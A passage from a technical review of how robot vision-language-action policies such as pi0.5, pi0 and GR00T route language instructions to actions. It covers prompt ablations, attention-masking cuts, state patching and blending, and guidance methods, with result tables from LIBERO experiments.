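| pi0.5 | Object | 91.0% | 31.6% |
| pi0.5 | Spatial | 91.0% | 55.0% |
| pi0.5 | LIBERO-10 | 86.4% | 56.6% |
| GR00T N1.5 | Goal | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | Object | 93.0% | 70.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | LIBERO-10 | 83.0% | 67.0% |
| SmolVLA | Object | 89.2% | 0.0% |

pi0.5 loses almost everything on Goal but only about a third of its successes on LIBERO-10. All ten Goal tasks start from the same picture, so a policy that always did the same task would still succeed in 10% of episodes. In LIBERO-10, most tasks have a scene of their own, and the policy can often recognise the task from the objects in view.

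An earlier workshop abstract by Grant and colleagues reported nearly the opposite. It stated that policies did as well with an empty prompt as with the correct one (p > 0.24) and that the language pathway was "read but not used". The choice of suites could explain part of the discrepancy, since OpenVLA-OFT keeps 96% on Object without a prompt. But pi0.5 loses at least 29 points on every suite in the later, much larger set of rollouts, so the abstract's conclusion does not hold for that model. Both versions report that a simple classifier can identify the kind of prompt from the policy's internal states with about 99% accuracy. This result is compatible with either conclusion, because the states can contain information that does not affect the action.

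A policy can also depend on the instruction without interpreting it correctly. When Grant and colleagues put "do not" in front of the task, pi0.5 still completed it in 96.7% of 30 episodes, compared with 86.7% under the normal instruction. The words were enough to identify the task, but the negation had no visible effect.

SmolVLA failed in all 500 Object episodes without an instruction, and in a smaller test it did no better with a one-token prompt or an irrelevant one. Yet Zhang and colleagues found that when a proper instruction names a different object, SmolVLA usually goes to the original task's location. It seems to need a normal sentence but to make little use of the object's name, so failure with an empty prompt is limited evidence that a model uses the instruction's content. GR00T does respond to the name. Asking it for the wrong object lowered success on the scene's task to 50%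 on Object and 47% on LIBERO-10, about 20 points below its scores with no prompt.

### Closing one route at a time in pi0.5

Masking attention avoids the unfamiliar prompt and can block each of the two routes separately. Shi and colleagues applied two cuts to every layer of a pi0.5 model fine-tuned on LIBERO. The text cut stops action tokens from attending to any text token, including the start token and the newline. The backbone cut stops image and text tokens from attending to each other. Each success rate comes from 200 episodes.

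| Suite | No cut | Text cut | Backbone cut | Both cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 96.0% | 96.5% | 11.5% | 10.5% |
| Spatial | 98.5% | 99.0% | 77.0% | 70.5% |
| Object | 99.5% | 98.0% | 71.5% | 46.0% |
| LIBERO-10 | 93.5% | 39.0% | 0.0% | 71.5% |

The Goal results are the most informative because the scene doesn't reveal the task. With the text cut, the action tokens cannot attend to any of the words, yet pi0.5 still does the right task, out of ten, in 96.5% of episodes. The image tokens must therefore carry enough of the instruction to identify the task. With the backbone cut, the image tokens carry none of the instruction, and success falls to about the rate pi0.5 would get by attempting the same task in every episode.

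The backbone cut leaves the direct route open. Closing that route as well has no measurable effect on Goal, where success changes by only one point, with a 95% interval of about six points either way. On Object, closing it lowers success from 71.5% to 46.0%, a difference well outside chance. This may be because an Object task often needs only a choice between two familiar places, while Goal requires different kinds of movement. The 6.5-point difference on Spatial could be chance.

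These figures may understate what the direct route can do, because the backbone cut also stops the instruction tokens from attending to the images, which produces text states that never occur in normal use. No one appears to have tested blocking only the attention from image tokens to the instruction on Goal.

With both cuts, pi0.5 has no access to the instruction, much as with an empty prompt. Yet it scores higher than Grant and colleagues' pi0.5 did with an empty prompt, by about 15 points on Object, Spatial and LIBERO-10 and by 5 on Goal. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different checkpoints, but it fits the suspicion that an empty prompt hurts performance partly because it is unfamiliar.

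Shi and colleagues also stopped the action tokens from attending to images. Success fell to 4% on Goal and 0% elsewhere, but we can infer little about the instruction from this, because the block removes the camera view along with the instruction's route through the images. A robot that cannot locate anything will fail even if it receives the instruction.

In OpenVLA, by contrast, hiding the prompt from the action tokens reduced success to 0% on all four suites, from between 58.0% and 75.5%. OpenVLA's image tokens come before the prompt under a causal mask, so they cannot carry the instruction to the action tokens. This is probably not the only reason for the failure, because success fell to zero even on suites where the scene often identifies the task. The text tokens also combine the words with the images, and hiding them may break action prediction altogether. When the researchers hid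 the image tokens instead, OpenVLA still succeeded in 44.0% of Spatial episodes, so its text tokens evidently hold a good deal of visual information.

### Why both cuts do less harm than one on LIBERO-10

On LIBERO-10, the success rate is 39.0% with the text cut, 0% with the backbone cut, and 71.5% with both. The action tokens have less access to the instruction under both cuts than under either one, so missing information cannot explain why each cut alone does more harm. Much of that harm must come from disrupting the policy in some other way.

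A plausible explanation is that the backbone cut leaves the action tokens attending to abnormal text states, which the text cut then hides. The policy could then recognise the task from the scene, as it does with an empty prompt. It is less clear why the same abnormal states help on Object but make every LIBERO-10 episode fail. The long tasks involve many more replanning steps, so a small disturbance has more chances to make them fail.

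The 39.0% is stranger, since the backbone works normally there and only the action tokens can't access the text. Shi and colleagues investigated this by hiding the instruction's words and the two other text tokens separately, with the backbone intact.

| Suite | Nothing hidden | Instruction hidden | Start and newline hidden | All text hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 96.0% | 97.0% | 97.5% | 96.5% |
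| Spatial | 98.5% | 100.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Object | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 98.0% |
| LIBERO-10 | 93.5% | 86.0% | 57.5% | 39.0% |

Hiding the instruction lowers the score by only 1.3 points on average and by 7.5 points on LIBERO-10. Hiding the start and newline tokens lowers the LIBERO-10 score by 36.0 points. Most of the drop to 39.0% therefore comes from two tokens that have no task content of their own, so that part of the drop does not measure the loss of the direct route. The 7.5-point drop is a better estimate of what the direct route adds on long tasks, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 13 points if the episodes are independent.

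The model needs more than the start and newline tokens to perform the tasks. When these were the only prefix tokens the action tokens could attend to, success was 1.5% on Goal and 0% on the other suites.

It is unclear which of the two tokens causes the loss. In Zheng and colleagues' tests on RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark, masking the start token barely changed pi0.5's action chunk, and zeroing its value raised success. If the start token matters as little in LIBERO, the newline is the more likely cause. The newline comes after the instruction and can attend to the whole prefix, so it may hold both scene and task information. But the two studies used different checkpoints, benchmarks and edits, and hiding both tokens could do damage that hiding either one alone would not.

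If a newline has absorbed the instruction, it could still pass that content to the action tokens when the direct cut hides only the instruction's words. This does not matter on the three suites of short tasks, because pi0.5 succeeds there with all of the text hidden. On LIBERO-10, some instruction content could still reach the action tokens through the newline.

These two tokens may also explain the gap between 0% and 71.5%, but Shi and colleagues did not hide them and the instruction separately while the backbone cut was in place. Hiding the start and newline tokens does harm in an ordinary run, so it could help here only if the backbone cut had made their states misleading. That could happen if the cut also separated them from the images. Testing this would require the backbone cut with only the instruction hidden, and again with only the start and newline tokens hidden. If success returns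 to about 70% in the second condition, those tokens are responsible.

### How a patch can work at positions the action expert doesn't need

pi0.5 still scores 97.0% on Goal when its action tokens cannot attend to the instruction positions. Yet Grant and colleagues restored nearly all of the lost performance on Goal by patching those same positions. The two results are compatible if the patched content reached the action expert through the image tokens, which could attend to the edited states in the later backbone layers.

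Two further results fit this account. Grant and colleagues' edit on pi0.5 worked only in earlier layers, where more layers remain for image tokens to take up the change. Shi and colleagues' backbone cut, which prevents image tokens from taking up the instruction, reduces performance on Goal to chance.

This is an inference across different checkpoints, and no one has tested it in a single model. Grant and colleagues' pi0.5 generates 50 actions at a time, while the one in which Zhang and colleagues made their cuts generates ten. The direct route could also matter more under a filler prompt than in a normal run, because the image tokens then contain no goal. Repeating the patch with one route closed would test the inference. If it is right, the patch should still work with the direct route cut and fail when image tokens cannot attend to the instruction.

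### Moving the object

In a familiar scene, a robot can reach the milk by finding it in the image or by going to where it always was in training. Zhang and colleagues distinguished the two by swapping the requested object with another without changing the instruction. The table shows where the gripper first closed in five Object tasks. Unlike Shi and colleagues' backbone cut, the image cut works in only one direction.

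| Policy and cut | Moved object | Its old place | Other familiar place | Elsewhere | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pi0.5, no cut | 29 | 119 | 14 | 38 | 15 |
| pi0.5, image route cut | 0 | 112 | 33 | 55 | 5 |
| pi0.5, direct route cut | 64 | 61 | 41 | 34 | 81 |
| pi0.5, both cut | 4 | 86 | 74 | 36 | 8 |
| pi0, no cut | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| pi0, image route cut | 0 | 126 | 72 | 2 | 22 |
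| pi0, direct route cut | 0 | 198 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| pi0, both cut | 2 | 128 | 69 | 1 | 19 |

Each row covers 200 episodes. The "other familiar place" is where the target of other Object tasks stood in training. In two of the five tasks, the moved object itself stood there, and the count of reaches excludes the times the gripper closed there. This is why pi0.5 can complete the task in 81 episodes with only 64 counted reaches.

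Without a cut, pi0.5 reaches the moved object in 29 episodes and goes to its old place in 119. Cutting the image route eliminates the reaches to the object, while cutting the direct route more than doubles them. The image route therefore draws the arm towards the object, while the direct route draws it towards the object's old place. The extra reaches depend on the image route, because pi0.5 reaches the object in only four episodes when both routes are cut. A repeat with 250 episodes per condition gave the same pattern, with 35 reaches without a cut, none with the image route cut and 71 with the direct route cut.

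The two routes agree in the original scenes, where 199 of 200 reaches had remained after the direct cut. In the 250-episode repeat, pi0.5 reached the requested object in 249 episodes with the direct cut and 213 with the image cut, so either route is usually enough in these scenes.

The image cut also reduced the action tokens' attention to the moved object's patches to about half (0.54 times the usual level in the median episode). With the direct cut, this attention stayed almost the same (1.04 times), even though the arm reached the object more often. The direct cut probably works by removing a competing influence rather than by making the object more prominent to the action tokens.

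Zhang and colleagues then limited each cut to the tokens of the object's name. Preventing the image tokens from attending to the name still eliminated all reaches, so the image route depends on the name. Preventing the action tokens from attending to it left 30 reaches, about as many as with no cut. On the direct route, the other words probably carry enough information from the name to keep the arm reaching for the old place. A patch at the position of "milk" alone could therefore fail on the direct route, even if a patch of the whole instruction would work.

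Zhang and colleagues also used the two cuts to build a guidance method that strengthens one route and weakens the other during denoising.

### How a name changes the image tokens

When Zhang and colleagues replaced only the requested object's name, the image tokens showing the named objects changed more than other image tokens in pi0.5 and less in pi0. The table breaks this down by layer and adds the values. It covers 100 starting frames with moved objects, each with five substitute names. A ratio above 1 means the change is concentrated on the named object.

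| Backbone layers | Stored state | pi0.5, requested object | pi0.5, substitute | pi0, requested object | pi0, substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 6th | Keys | 1.88 | 1.94 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 2nd to 6th | Values | 1.89 | 1.99 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| 7th to 12th | Keys | 1.65 | 1.94 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| 7th to 12th | Values | 1.66 | 1.78 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| 13th to 18th | Keys | 1.62 | 1.84 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
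| 13th to 18th | Values | 1.71 | 1.73 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

These are medians over ten tasks, and the separation holds in every task. The lowest ratio for pi0.5 is 1.17, and the highest for pi0 is 0.89. The first layer is missing because the image route starts at the second layer.

A change in the keys can alter how much attention a patch receives, which fits pi0.5's drop in attention to the moved object under the image cut. However, the measurement covers only the size of the change, and a patch could change a lot without encoding "reach here".

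Attention in the opposite direction shows a similar contrast. Averaged over nine moved objects, the name tokens in pi0.5 attended to the object's patches 6.4 times as much as to an average patch, compared with 0.8 times in pi0. This difference was already present before training on LIBERO. PaliGemma, before any robot training, and the pi0.5 base model both attended to moved objects by name, but the pi0 base model no longer did.

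### In pi0, the image route leads to the old place

pi0 never reached the moved object without a cut, and cutting the direct route did not change that. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its weak link between names and objects. The counts also suggest something about which route pi0 uses.

With the direct route cut, pi0 went to the old place in 198 of 200 episodes, compared with 197 with no cut. With the image route cut, it went to the old place in 126 episodes and to the other familiar place in 72. Cutting both routes gave similar counts (128 and 69). The image route therefore kept the arm going consistently to the old place, and the direct route made no visible difference whether or not the image route was cut.

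In pi0.5, Zhang and colleagues trace the habit of returning to an object's old place to the direct route. In pi0, the same habit seems to depend on image tokens that have absorbed the instruction. This fits the key and value measurements, in which a new name changed pi0's image tokens, but mostly those away from the named objects. Such a change could carry the instruction to the action expert by indicating which familiar place to go to, without marking where the object is now.

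pi0 completed 22 tasks with the image route cut and none without a cut. This is no improvement in its use of the instruction. In two of the tasks, the requested object stood at the other familiar place, and the arm now went there more often.

### A second instruction on the direct route

The patching studies did not include the cleanest test of the direct route, in which only the action tokens receive a different instruction. Zhang and colleagues ran a small version of this test on pi0.5, using two scenes with moved objects and 50 episodes per condition. The action tokens attended to the scene's instruction, to an instruction for a second object, or to no instruction. The image tokens attended to the scene's instruction or to none.

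In the orange juice scene, the second instruction redirected the arm when only the action tokens attended to it. When the image tokens still attended to the orange juice instruction, 16 of 50 first closes were at the second object's training place, compared with none when the action tokens attended to the original instruction or to no instruction. When the image tokens attended to no instruction, all 50 first closes were there, compared with 30 when the action tokens attended to no instruction either. States for another instruction can therefore steer the arm through the direct route alone, and they do so more reliably when the image tokens carry no conflicting instruction.

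The alphabet soup scene gave a different result. With the scene's own instruction on the direct route, the arm closed its gripper at the soup's old place in 29 episodes and reached the moved soup in 21. With the second instruction there instead, those counts were 9 and 41, but removing the instruction from the direct route had the same effect. The second instruction therefore only stopped the direct route from steering the arm to the old place, and the image route guided the arm to the moved soup.

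So the swap conveyed a new destination in one of the two scenes. That destination had appeared in training, and the study did not test whether the robot would then do the second object's task. The design also differs from Grant and colleagues' filler experiment, where the objects are in their usual places and a successful patch has to supply a missing goal. The result still shows that the direct route can carry information about which object the instruction names, although pi0.5 rarely needs that route in familiar scenes.

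### Copying image states from a run with another instruction

The cuts show that pi0.5 depends on its image tokens for the instruction. A patch can test whether those tokens are also enough to redirect the arm. In *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains*, Swann and colleagues ran this test on pi0.5, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot in scenes with two objects. They copied states at selected positions inside the backbone and let the later layers continue.

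They compared three kinds of donor run to find out what the states contain. In the first, the instruction names the other object in the same scene. In the second, it names the same object, but the two objects have swapped places. In the third, the instruction names the other object and the objects have also swapped places, so the named object is where the recipient's is. The table shows what the arm should do for each kind of copied information.

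| Copied information | Other object requested | Objects exchanged | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout of the scene | Stays | Switches | Switches |
| Which object to pick up | Switches | Stays | Switches |
| Which location to reach for | Switches | Switches | Stays |

The score measures progress towards the other object's trajectory, where 1 is the full distance. Each result for one layer and one group of positions is an average over 416 patches (26 pairs of runs, patched in both directions, with eight noise samples each).

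In the early layers of pi0.5, the image tokens behave like a picture of the scene. Copying them redirects the arm when the layout differs, with scores close to 1 for the wrist camera. In intermediate layers, copying them also redirects the arm when only the instruction differs. The images are identical in that case, so the difference between the image states must come from the instruction. When both the layout and the instruction differ, the effect of copying declines at these depths, which is consistent with the states specifying a location to reach for.

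Swann and colleagues show the scores for pi0.5's image tokens as heat-map colours. For the layers where the action expert is most sensitive, they report scores of 0.42 to 0.88 across models and groups of positions when the target location differs. When the request and layout both change but the target location stays the same, the score is at most 0.05. The higher range cannot apply to the image tokens of MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot when only the instruction differs, because those tokens contain no information from the instruction.

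Cutting the image route in pi0.5 removes the instruction's influence on Goal. Copying the route's contents from another run shifts the planned movement towards another object, which is further evidence that the instruction acts through this route. The copying evidence is not entirely clean, because the edit is made upstream and part of its effect could reach the action expert through the text tokens. The score is also based on the movement predicted at the start of an episode, not on whether the robot reached the object.

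The study found location information in the text tokens as well as the image tokens. Early in the backbone, the state for an object's name encodes the object's identity. Copying the state for "banana" makes the arm reach for the banana in the recipient's scene, even if the banana stood elsewhere in the donor's. But in deeper layers, copying text states redirects the arm even when both runs have the same instruction and only the objects' places differ. These states must therefore contain information about the scene. At one layer in MolmoAct2, copying as few as four text tokens retained 89% of the effect of copying all of them.

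This seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' results, where the direct route steers pi0.5 towards an object's old location. If text states contain the object's current location, cutting them off should not help the arm find it. Training may explain the difference. The LIBERO model had seen each object in one fixed place, so the action expert could learn to associate a name with a destination and make little use of the current location in the text states. Swann and colleagues' scenes swap two objects between two locations, so a remembered location is less likely to determine the result. Their text patches could also have worked indirectly, because the change can spread to pi0.5's image tokens. A cache-only patch of the text positions, in LIBERO scenes with moved objects, would show whether the current location can reach the action expert directly from the text states.

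## Blending and scaling instruction states

The edits so far either replace an instruction's states or hide them. An experimenter can also blend gradually from one instruction's states to another's, or scale up the difference an instruction makes. Blending tests whether intermediate states produce intermediate behaviour. Such edits have also made pi0 and pi0.5 succeed at tasks they normally fail.

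### Three places to blend

Let z₁ and z₂ be the states at one token position under two instructions. Linear interpolation replaces the state with

z(α) = (1 − α)z₁ + αz₂

At α = 0 the first instruction's states are unchanged, at α = 1 the second instruction's states replace them, and at α = 0.5 the result is the average of the two. Scaling an instruction is the same operation with a filler as the first instruction. In that case, α sets the strength of the second instruction, and values above 1 exaggerate it.

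An experimenter can blend the input embeddings, the word vectors that enter the first layer. The backbone then processes the mixture like any other prompt, and both routes carry it, but the average of "milk" and "ketchup" is not the embedding of any word the policy saw in training. Blending hidden states inside the backbone is an upstream edit, so in pi0 the mixture can reach the image tokens in later layers. Blending the cached keys and values affects only the direct route.

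In pi0, blending hidden states gives different keys from blending the keys themselves, because the backbone rescales each vector to a standard length before computing its key and value. If two states have equal length and are at right angles, their average is 0.71 times as long as either one. Rescaling restores the full length, so the resulting key is 1.41 times as long as the average of the two original keys. In GR00T, each cross-attention layer projects the output vectors linearly, so blending those vectors blends all the keys and values in the same proportion.

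No published study appears to have blended two instructions' cached keys and values in pi0 or GR00T. Existing experiments blend embeddings, hidden states or predicted velocities instead.

### Why equal steps in the states give unequal steps in the action

Blending only the values leaves the attention weights fixed, so the layer's output changes in proportion to α. Blending the keys also changes the weights, and because of the softmax, they don't change in proportion to α. Suppose an action token attends to an image token with value 0 and to one instruction token. Under the first instruction, the instruction token has value 1 and scores 4 below the image token. Under the second, it has value −1 and scores 4 above the image token.

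| α | Score relative to image token | Weight on instruction | Value | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 0.25 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 0.88 | −0.5 | −0.44 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.98 | −1 | −0.98 |

The first quarter of the blend moves the output slightly in the wrong direction, and nearly all of the change comes in the second half. A real policy repeats this over many attention heads, layers and denoising steps.

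Even if the actions change smoothly with the blend, they can be useless, because the average of two plans may accomplish neither task. If the milk is on the left and the ketchup on the right, an arm that reaches halfway between them grasps nothing. In the one-number example of flow matching, where one instruction has the target 1 and the other −1, averaging the two velocities at every step always ends at 0. Blending the states could give a different result, because the network might respond to blended states as it would to an ambiguous instruction with equal odds for the two targets. The starting noise would then determine which target the action chunk moves towards.

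The most detailed measurements come from states inside the action expert rather than instruction states. Grant and colleagues blended the outputs of pi0.5's last two action-expert layers with states recorded during another Goal task (the source task). They ran seven pairs of tasks five times at each blending strength and classified each episode by whether its actions were more similar to those of the source task or the instructed task.

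| α | Classified as source task | Instructed task completed | Similarity to source | Similarity to instructed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0/35 | 34/35 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 4/35 | 19/35 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 34/35 | 3/35 | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| 0.75 | 35/35 | 5/35 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 35/35 | 4/35 | 0.55 | 0.15 |

The count jumps from 4 to 34 between α = 0.25 and α = 0.5. Part of this jump comes from the classification, which turns a gradual shift into a yes-or-no result. But similarity to the instructed task also changes unevenly, falling by 0.47 in that interval and by 0.12 in the one before. At α = 0.25, at least 12 of the 35 episodes neither completed the instructed task nor counted as the source task, as one would expect if a weak blend often disrupts the original plan without replacing it with another.

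Similarity to the source is highest at α = 0.5, not at full strength. The mismatched noise described earlier probably explains this, because a half-strength blend still lets the action expert respond to its own starting noise.

### Li's interpolation between two tasks

Li used blending to make pi0 do tasks that combine parts of two tasks it had learned. For instance, pi0 can put cream cheese in a bowl and can put the bowl on the cabinet, but it fails to put the cream cheese on the cabinet. Li's benchmark, libero-ood, contains 20 such tasks. In each one, training covered the grasp and placement locations but not the path between them. Ten tasks build on the Goal suite and ten on the Spatial suite. Eight of the 20 involve objects or containers new to their scene.

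The simpler of Li's two methods blends the input embeddings e₁ and e₂ of the two known instructions:

e = (1 − α)e₁ + αe₂, with α = i/λ

where i is the current time step and λ is the average length of a LIBERO task. Here α depends on time. The prompt starts as the first task and turns gradually into the second, which it reaches at step λ.

The second method, text latent interpolation, leaves the new task's own instruction in the prompt and edits the hidden states at its positions. It uses the average states T₁ and T₂ of the two known tasks, the same "text latents" that restored pi0's performance under a blank prompt. At every layer, the edited state is

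h + [(1 − α)T₁ + αT₂] − [(1 − α)T₂ + αT₁]

Collecting terms gives

h + (1 − 2α)(T₁ − T₂)

At α = 0, the edit adds the first task's average and subtracts the second's. It shrinks to zero at α = 0.5, where pi0 runs unedited on an instruction that it almost always fails without an edit. The edit then reverses sign and grows, until at α = 1 it adds the second task's average and subtracts the first's. The method therefore applies a difference between the two tasks' averages, although its name suggests a mix of the two.

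Subtracting one average from the other also removes what they share, such as the general effects of having an instruction and much of the scene's content when both tasks come from the same scene. The subtraction matches words only roughly, because Li cuts off averages that are longer than the new instruction and pads shorter ones with zeros, so the contrast at one position may compare "cream" with "bowl".

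The table gives success rates for pi0, with ten runs per task.

| Method | Prompt | Goal-based tasks | Spatial-based tasks | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | New task | 2% | 16% | 9% |
| Blended embeddings | First task turning into second | 42% | 41% | 42% |
| Prompt switch | First task, then second | 72% | 66% | 69% |
| Text latent interpolation | New task | 85% | 81% | 83% |
| Both kinds of blending | First task turning into second | 85% | 69% | 77% |
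| Text latent interpolation | Blank | 33% | 18% | 25% |

The prompt switch gives pi0 the first task's instruction until step λ/2 and the second task's from then on, without blending them. This change accounts for most of the improvement, from 9% to 69%. Blending the embeddings of the same two instructions reaches only 42%, so the gradual transition seems to hurt performance. The comparison is imperfect because pi0 may react to a blended prompt before or after the halfway point, which would make the arm change course at the wrong time.

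Text latent interpolation beats the prompt switch by 14 points, with a 95% interval of about 6 to 22 if the runs are independent. Its edit changes sign at λ/2, exactly when the other method switches prompts, so it also works as a kind of switch. Unlike the prompt switch, though, it uses a prompt that names the right object and destination throughout, and its edit suppresses the task not currently needed as well as strengthening the one that is. Li's comparison does not show how much each of these two advantages contributes.

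The drop to 25% under a blank prompt shows that the edit relies on the new task's instruction. It is weaker evidence that the averages alone cannot specify a sequence of tasks, because near the midpoint of a blank run pi0 has no instruction, and the subtraction has removed everything the two tasks share. A fairer test would add T₁ to the blank prompt in the first half of the run and T₂ in the second, since adding the whole average worked well for single tasks.

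Li also tested three other policies on the benchmark without editing their states. UniVLA succeeded in 21% of runs, pi0-FAST in 15% and OpenVLA-OFT in 1%. Switching prompts helped only pi0-FAST, which rose to 35%, while UniVLA fell to 2% and OpenVLA-OFT to 0%.

### Whether the recombined skills are skills

Li concludes that pi0 has learned separate skills that can be combined, although it does not combine them by itself. Li's further experiments suggest a narrower reading. In one recombined task, the robot has to put orange juice on the stove. The juice stands where the wine bottle stood in training, and the wine bottle is elsewhere. Li used the embeddings and text latents of a wine bottle task to direct the grasp, so neither the prompt nor the edit mentioned orange juice. Pi0 picked up the juice and ignored the wine bottle. Across four tasks of this kind, it succeeded in 85% of runs. It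 also put an object into a basket when given the states for the stove, because the basket stood in the stove's old place.

So for pi0, the states for "wine bottle" seem to mean something like "the place where the wine bottle used to be". When Li moved the Object suite's targets to places that no target had occupied in training, all four policies failed every time. The arm went to the old place, picked up whatever was there and dropped it in the basket.

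pi0 can recombine two learned movements by following the first half of one and the second half of the other, along a path that no demonstration contained. But this does not require the model to combine the ideas of an object and a destination. The success of the prompt switch supports the simpler account, that pi0 joins two movements, because it only ever receives one familiar instruction at a time. Moving the objects in the recombined tasks would distinguish the two accounts. This test would be especially interesting on pi0.5, whose image tokens respond to a name mainly where the named object is.

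Results from *Escaping the instruction black hole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) help explain why the prompt switch works. Li, Liu and colleagues changed pi0.5's instruction partway through Goal episodes. When the new instruction named a different object, pi0.5 followed it in 12 of 48 trials at step 20 and in 1 of 48 at step 60. When the new instruction kept the object and changed only the destination, pi0.5 followed it in all 48 trials up to step 40 and in 14 of 16 at step 60. The recombined tasks resemble the second case because only the destination remains to be changed once the robot has grasped the object.

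Timing can still make the edit fail. Text latent interpolation never solved one task, which was to put the bowl next to the plate on the stove. Pi0 kept putting the bowl on the plate, as in the first of the two known tasks. Li suspects that the second task's states were too weak or that the edit did not fully remove the first task's states.

### One direction for a whole instruction

Li's edit adds a different vector at each word. Grant and colleagues tested whether a single vector could do the same job. They averaged the per-position differences between the true instruction and the filler over all instruction positions. With u as the unit vector in the resulting direction, the edit at every instruction position of one backbone layer is

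h ← h + ρ‖h‖u

where ρ sets the strength as a fraction of the state's own length. On pi0.5, with the filler as the prompt, this restored the chosen Goal task in 113 of 150 episodes. A random direction of the same size gave 6, and the filler alone gave 12. The edit worked on nine of the ten tasks.

This suggests that pi0.5 stores much of the goal as a signal that all the instruction positions share. Such a signal is easy for other tokens to pick up. If every instruction position has the same vector c added to its value, a token that attends to the instruction with weights pⱼ receives

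Σ pⱼ(vⱼ + c) = Σ pⱼvⱼ + c Σ pⱼ

The added part depends only on the total attention to the instruction, not on which words receive it. This is a simplification, because the real edit also changes the keys. Replacing the state at each position separately worked better, with 137 successes, so the individual positions probably hold useful information that the shared direction leaves out.

The direction also seems to have relatively few components. Grant and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each state with a small number of active features out of thousands. In another layer, a direction built from only 32 features gave 64 successes, compared with 74 for the full direction.

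On SmolVLA, the single direction failed in all 150 episodes, although replacing the states position by position had worked in 44 of 50. Grant and colleagues conclude that SmolVLA stores the goal separately at each position. The choice of tasks may have contributed, because they tested SmolVLA on the Object suite, where the instructions differ only in the object's name. Averaging over all positions dilutes the one or two that distinguish the tasks, while the shared wording remains at full strength. The Goal instructions used for pi0.5 differ in more words. But task choice cannot explain every such difference, because GR00T and X-VLA also lost most of the effect on Goal when the researchers averaged the edits over positions.

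The effect of strength on the result is mostly unknown. The researchers report that SmolVLA failed at every value of ρ they tried, and the 150 episodes are the total across those values. For pi0.5 they give a single count, so it isn't clear whether success rises gradually with ρ or jumps at a threshold, as it seems to do in the action expert. If they chose the best of several strengths using the same episodes, 113 is slightly too high, but this could hardly explain a gap of more than 100 episodes between it and the random direction.

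### Scaling the instruction's effect on the velocity

Instead of changing the states, an experimenter can measure what the instruction does to the predicted velocity and multiply that effect. At each denoising step, the action expert predicts a velocity v with the instruction and a velocity v[∅] without it. Instruction-free guidance then uses

ṽ = v + w(v − v[∅])

When w = 0, the formula gives the ordinary policy, and larger values of w strengthen the instruction's effect. Image generators use the same formula to make pictures match their captions more closely.

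The difference v − v[∅] combines the effects of both routes. In pi0.5, the image route draws the arm towards a moved object, and the direct route draws it towards the object's old position. Suppose that, along the line between these two positions, the image route contributes 0.2 towards the object and the direct route contributes 0.5 away from it. If the two effects are additive, the instruction contributes 0.3 away from the object, so any positive w pushes the arm away from the object, and a larger w pushes it harder.

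Zhang and colleagues therefore scale the two effects separately, in a method they call Pathway-Separated Guidance. They define

v_g = v − v[image tokens cannot attend to names]
v_d = v − v[action tokens cannot attend to the instruction]

and replace the velocity at every step with

ṽ = v + a·v_g − b·v_d

They use a = 5 and b = 1. Setting b = 1 removes the whole direct effect, so the result is the velocity under the direct cut plus five times the effect of the image route. In the example above, the formula would add 5 × 0.2 + 0.5 = 1.5 in the direction of the object.

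The mask for v_g is narrower than the image cut in the blocking experiments. It applies only to the main camera and only to the tokens of noun phrases, which a fixed rule finds in the instruction. The guidance changes only the arm's six motion dimensions, not the gripper command. It needs no training and no object positions, but each chunk takes one more pass over the images and instruction, and the action expert runs three times per step instead of once. A call takes about 0.25 seconds instead of 0.16.

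The comparison method is CAG, an existing form of instruction-free guidance, run at the strength its developers recommend for pi0.5. Each suite with moved objects has 500 episodes.

| Test | Measure | pi0.5 | With CAG | With separate scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object suite, objects moved | Reach | 22.0% | 26.6% | 52.6% |
| | Success | 16.6% | 16.4% | 40.8% |
| Goal suite, objects moved | Reach | 75.8% | 66.8% | 87.0% |
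| | Success | 33.2% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Spatial suite, objects moved | Reach | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| | Success | 45.2% | 45.8% | 52.4% |
| Instruction changed, scene unchanged | Reach | 44.6% | 47.7% | 50.4% |
| | Success | 29.6% | 32.1% | 34.3% |
| Original LIBERO | Success | 96.7% | 87.7% | 95.2% |

Separate scaling more than doubled pi0.5's reaches and successes on the Object suite, while CAG had almost no effect on success there. For the alphabet soup, CAG lowered reaches from 21 to 5 out of 50, and the gripper usually closed on the butter, which stood in the soup's old place. The two-route account predicts this. CAG also lowered success on the original tasks by nine points, and success on one of the long tasks fell from 70% to 8%.

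Strengthening the whole instruction can help. On LIBERO-CF, a benchmark that assigns different feasible instructions to LIBERO scenes, CAG raised the reach rate on the Spatial tasks from 30.3% to 41.9%, while separate scaling raised it to 38.8%. On the Object tasks, separate scaling reached 28.4%, compared with 13.6% for CAG.

### How much strength matters

Zhang and colleagues also varied a and b, which gives the best available evidence on scaling an instruction. Each row covers 200 episodes from the Object suite with moved objects.

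| a | b | Reaches | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 23 | 22 |
| 0 | 0 | 42 | 33 |
| 0 | 1 | 75 | 58 |
| 5 | 0 | 89 | 52 |
| 1 | 1 | 98 | 78 |
| 2 | 1 | 103 | 83 |
| 5 | 1 | 105 | 84 |
| 8 | 1 | 107 | 81 |

Each correction helps on its own, and using both gives the most successes. Once the direct effect is removed, strengthening the image route beyond a = 1 matters little. Raising a from 0 to 1 adds 23 reaches, and raising it from 1 to 8 adds 9 more. The researchers chose a = 5 because it did better than a = 2 on their development tasks, but the two settings perform almost equally on the starting states in this table.

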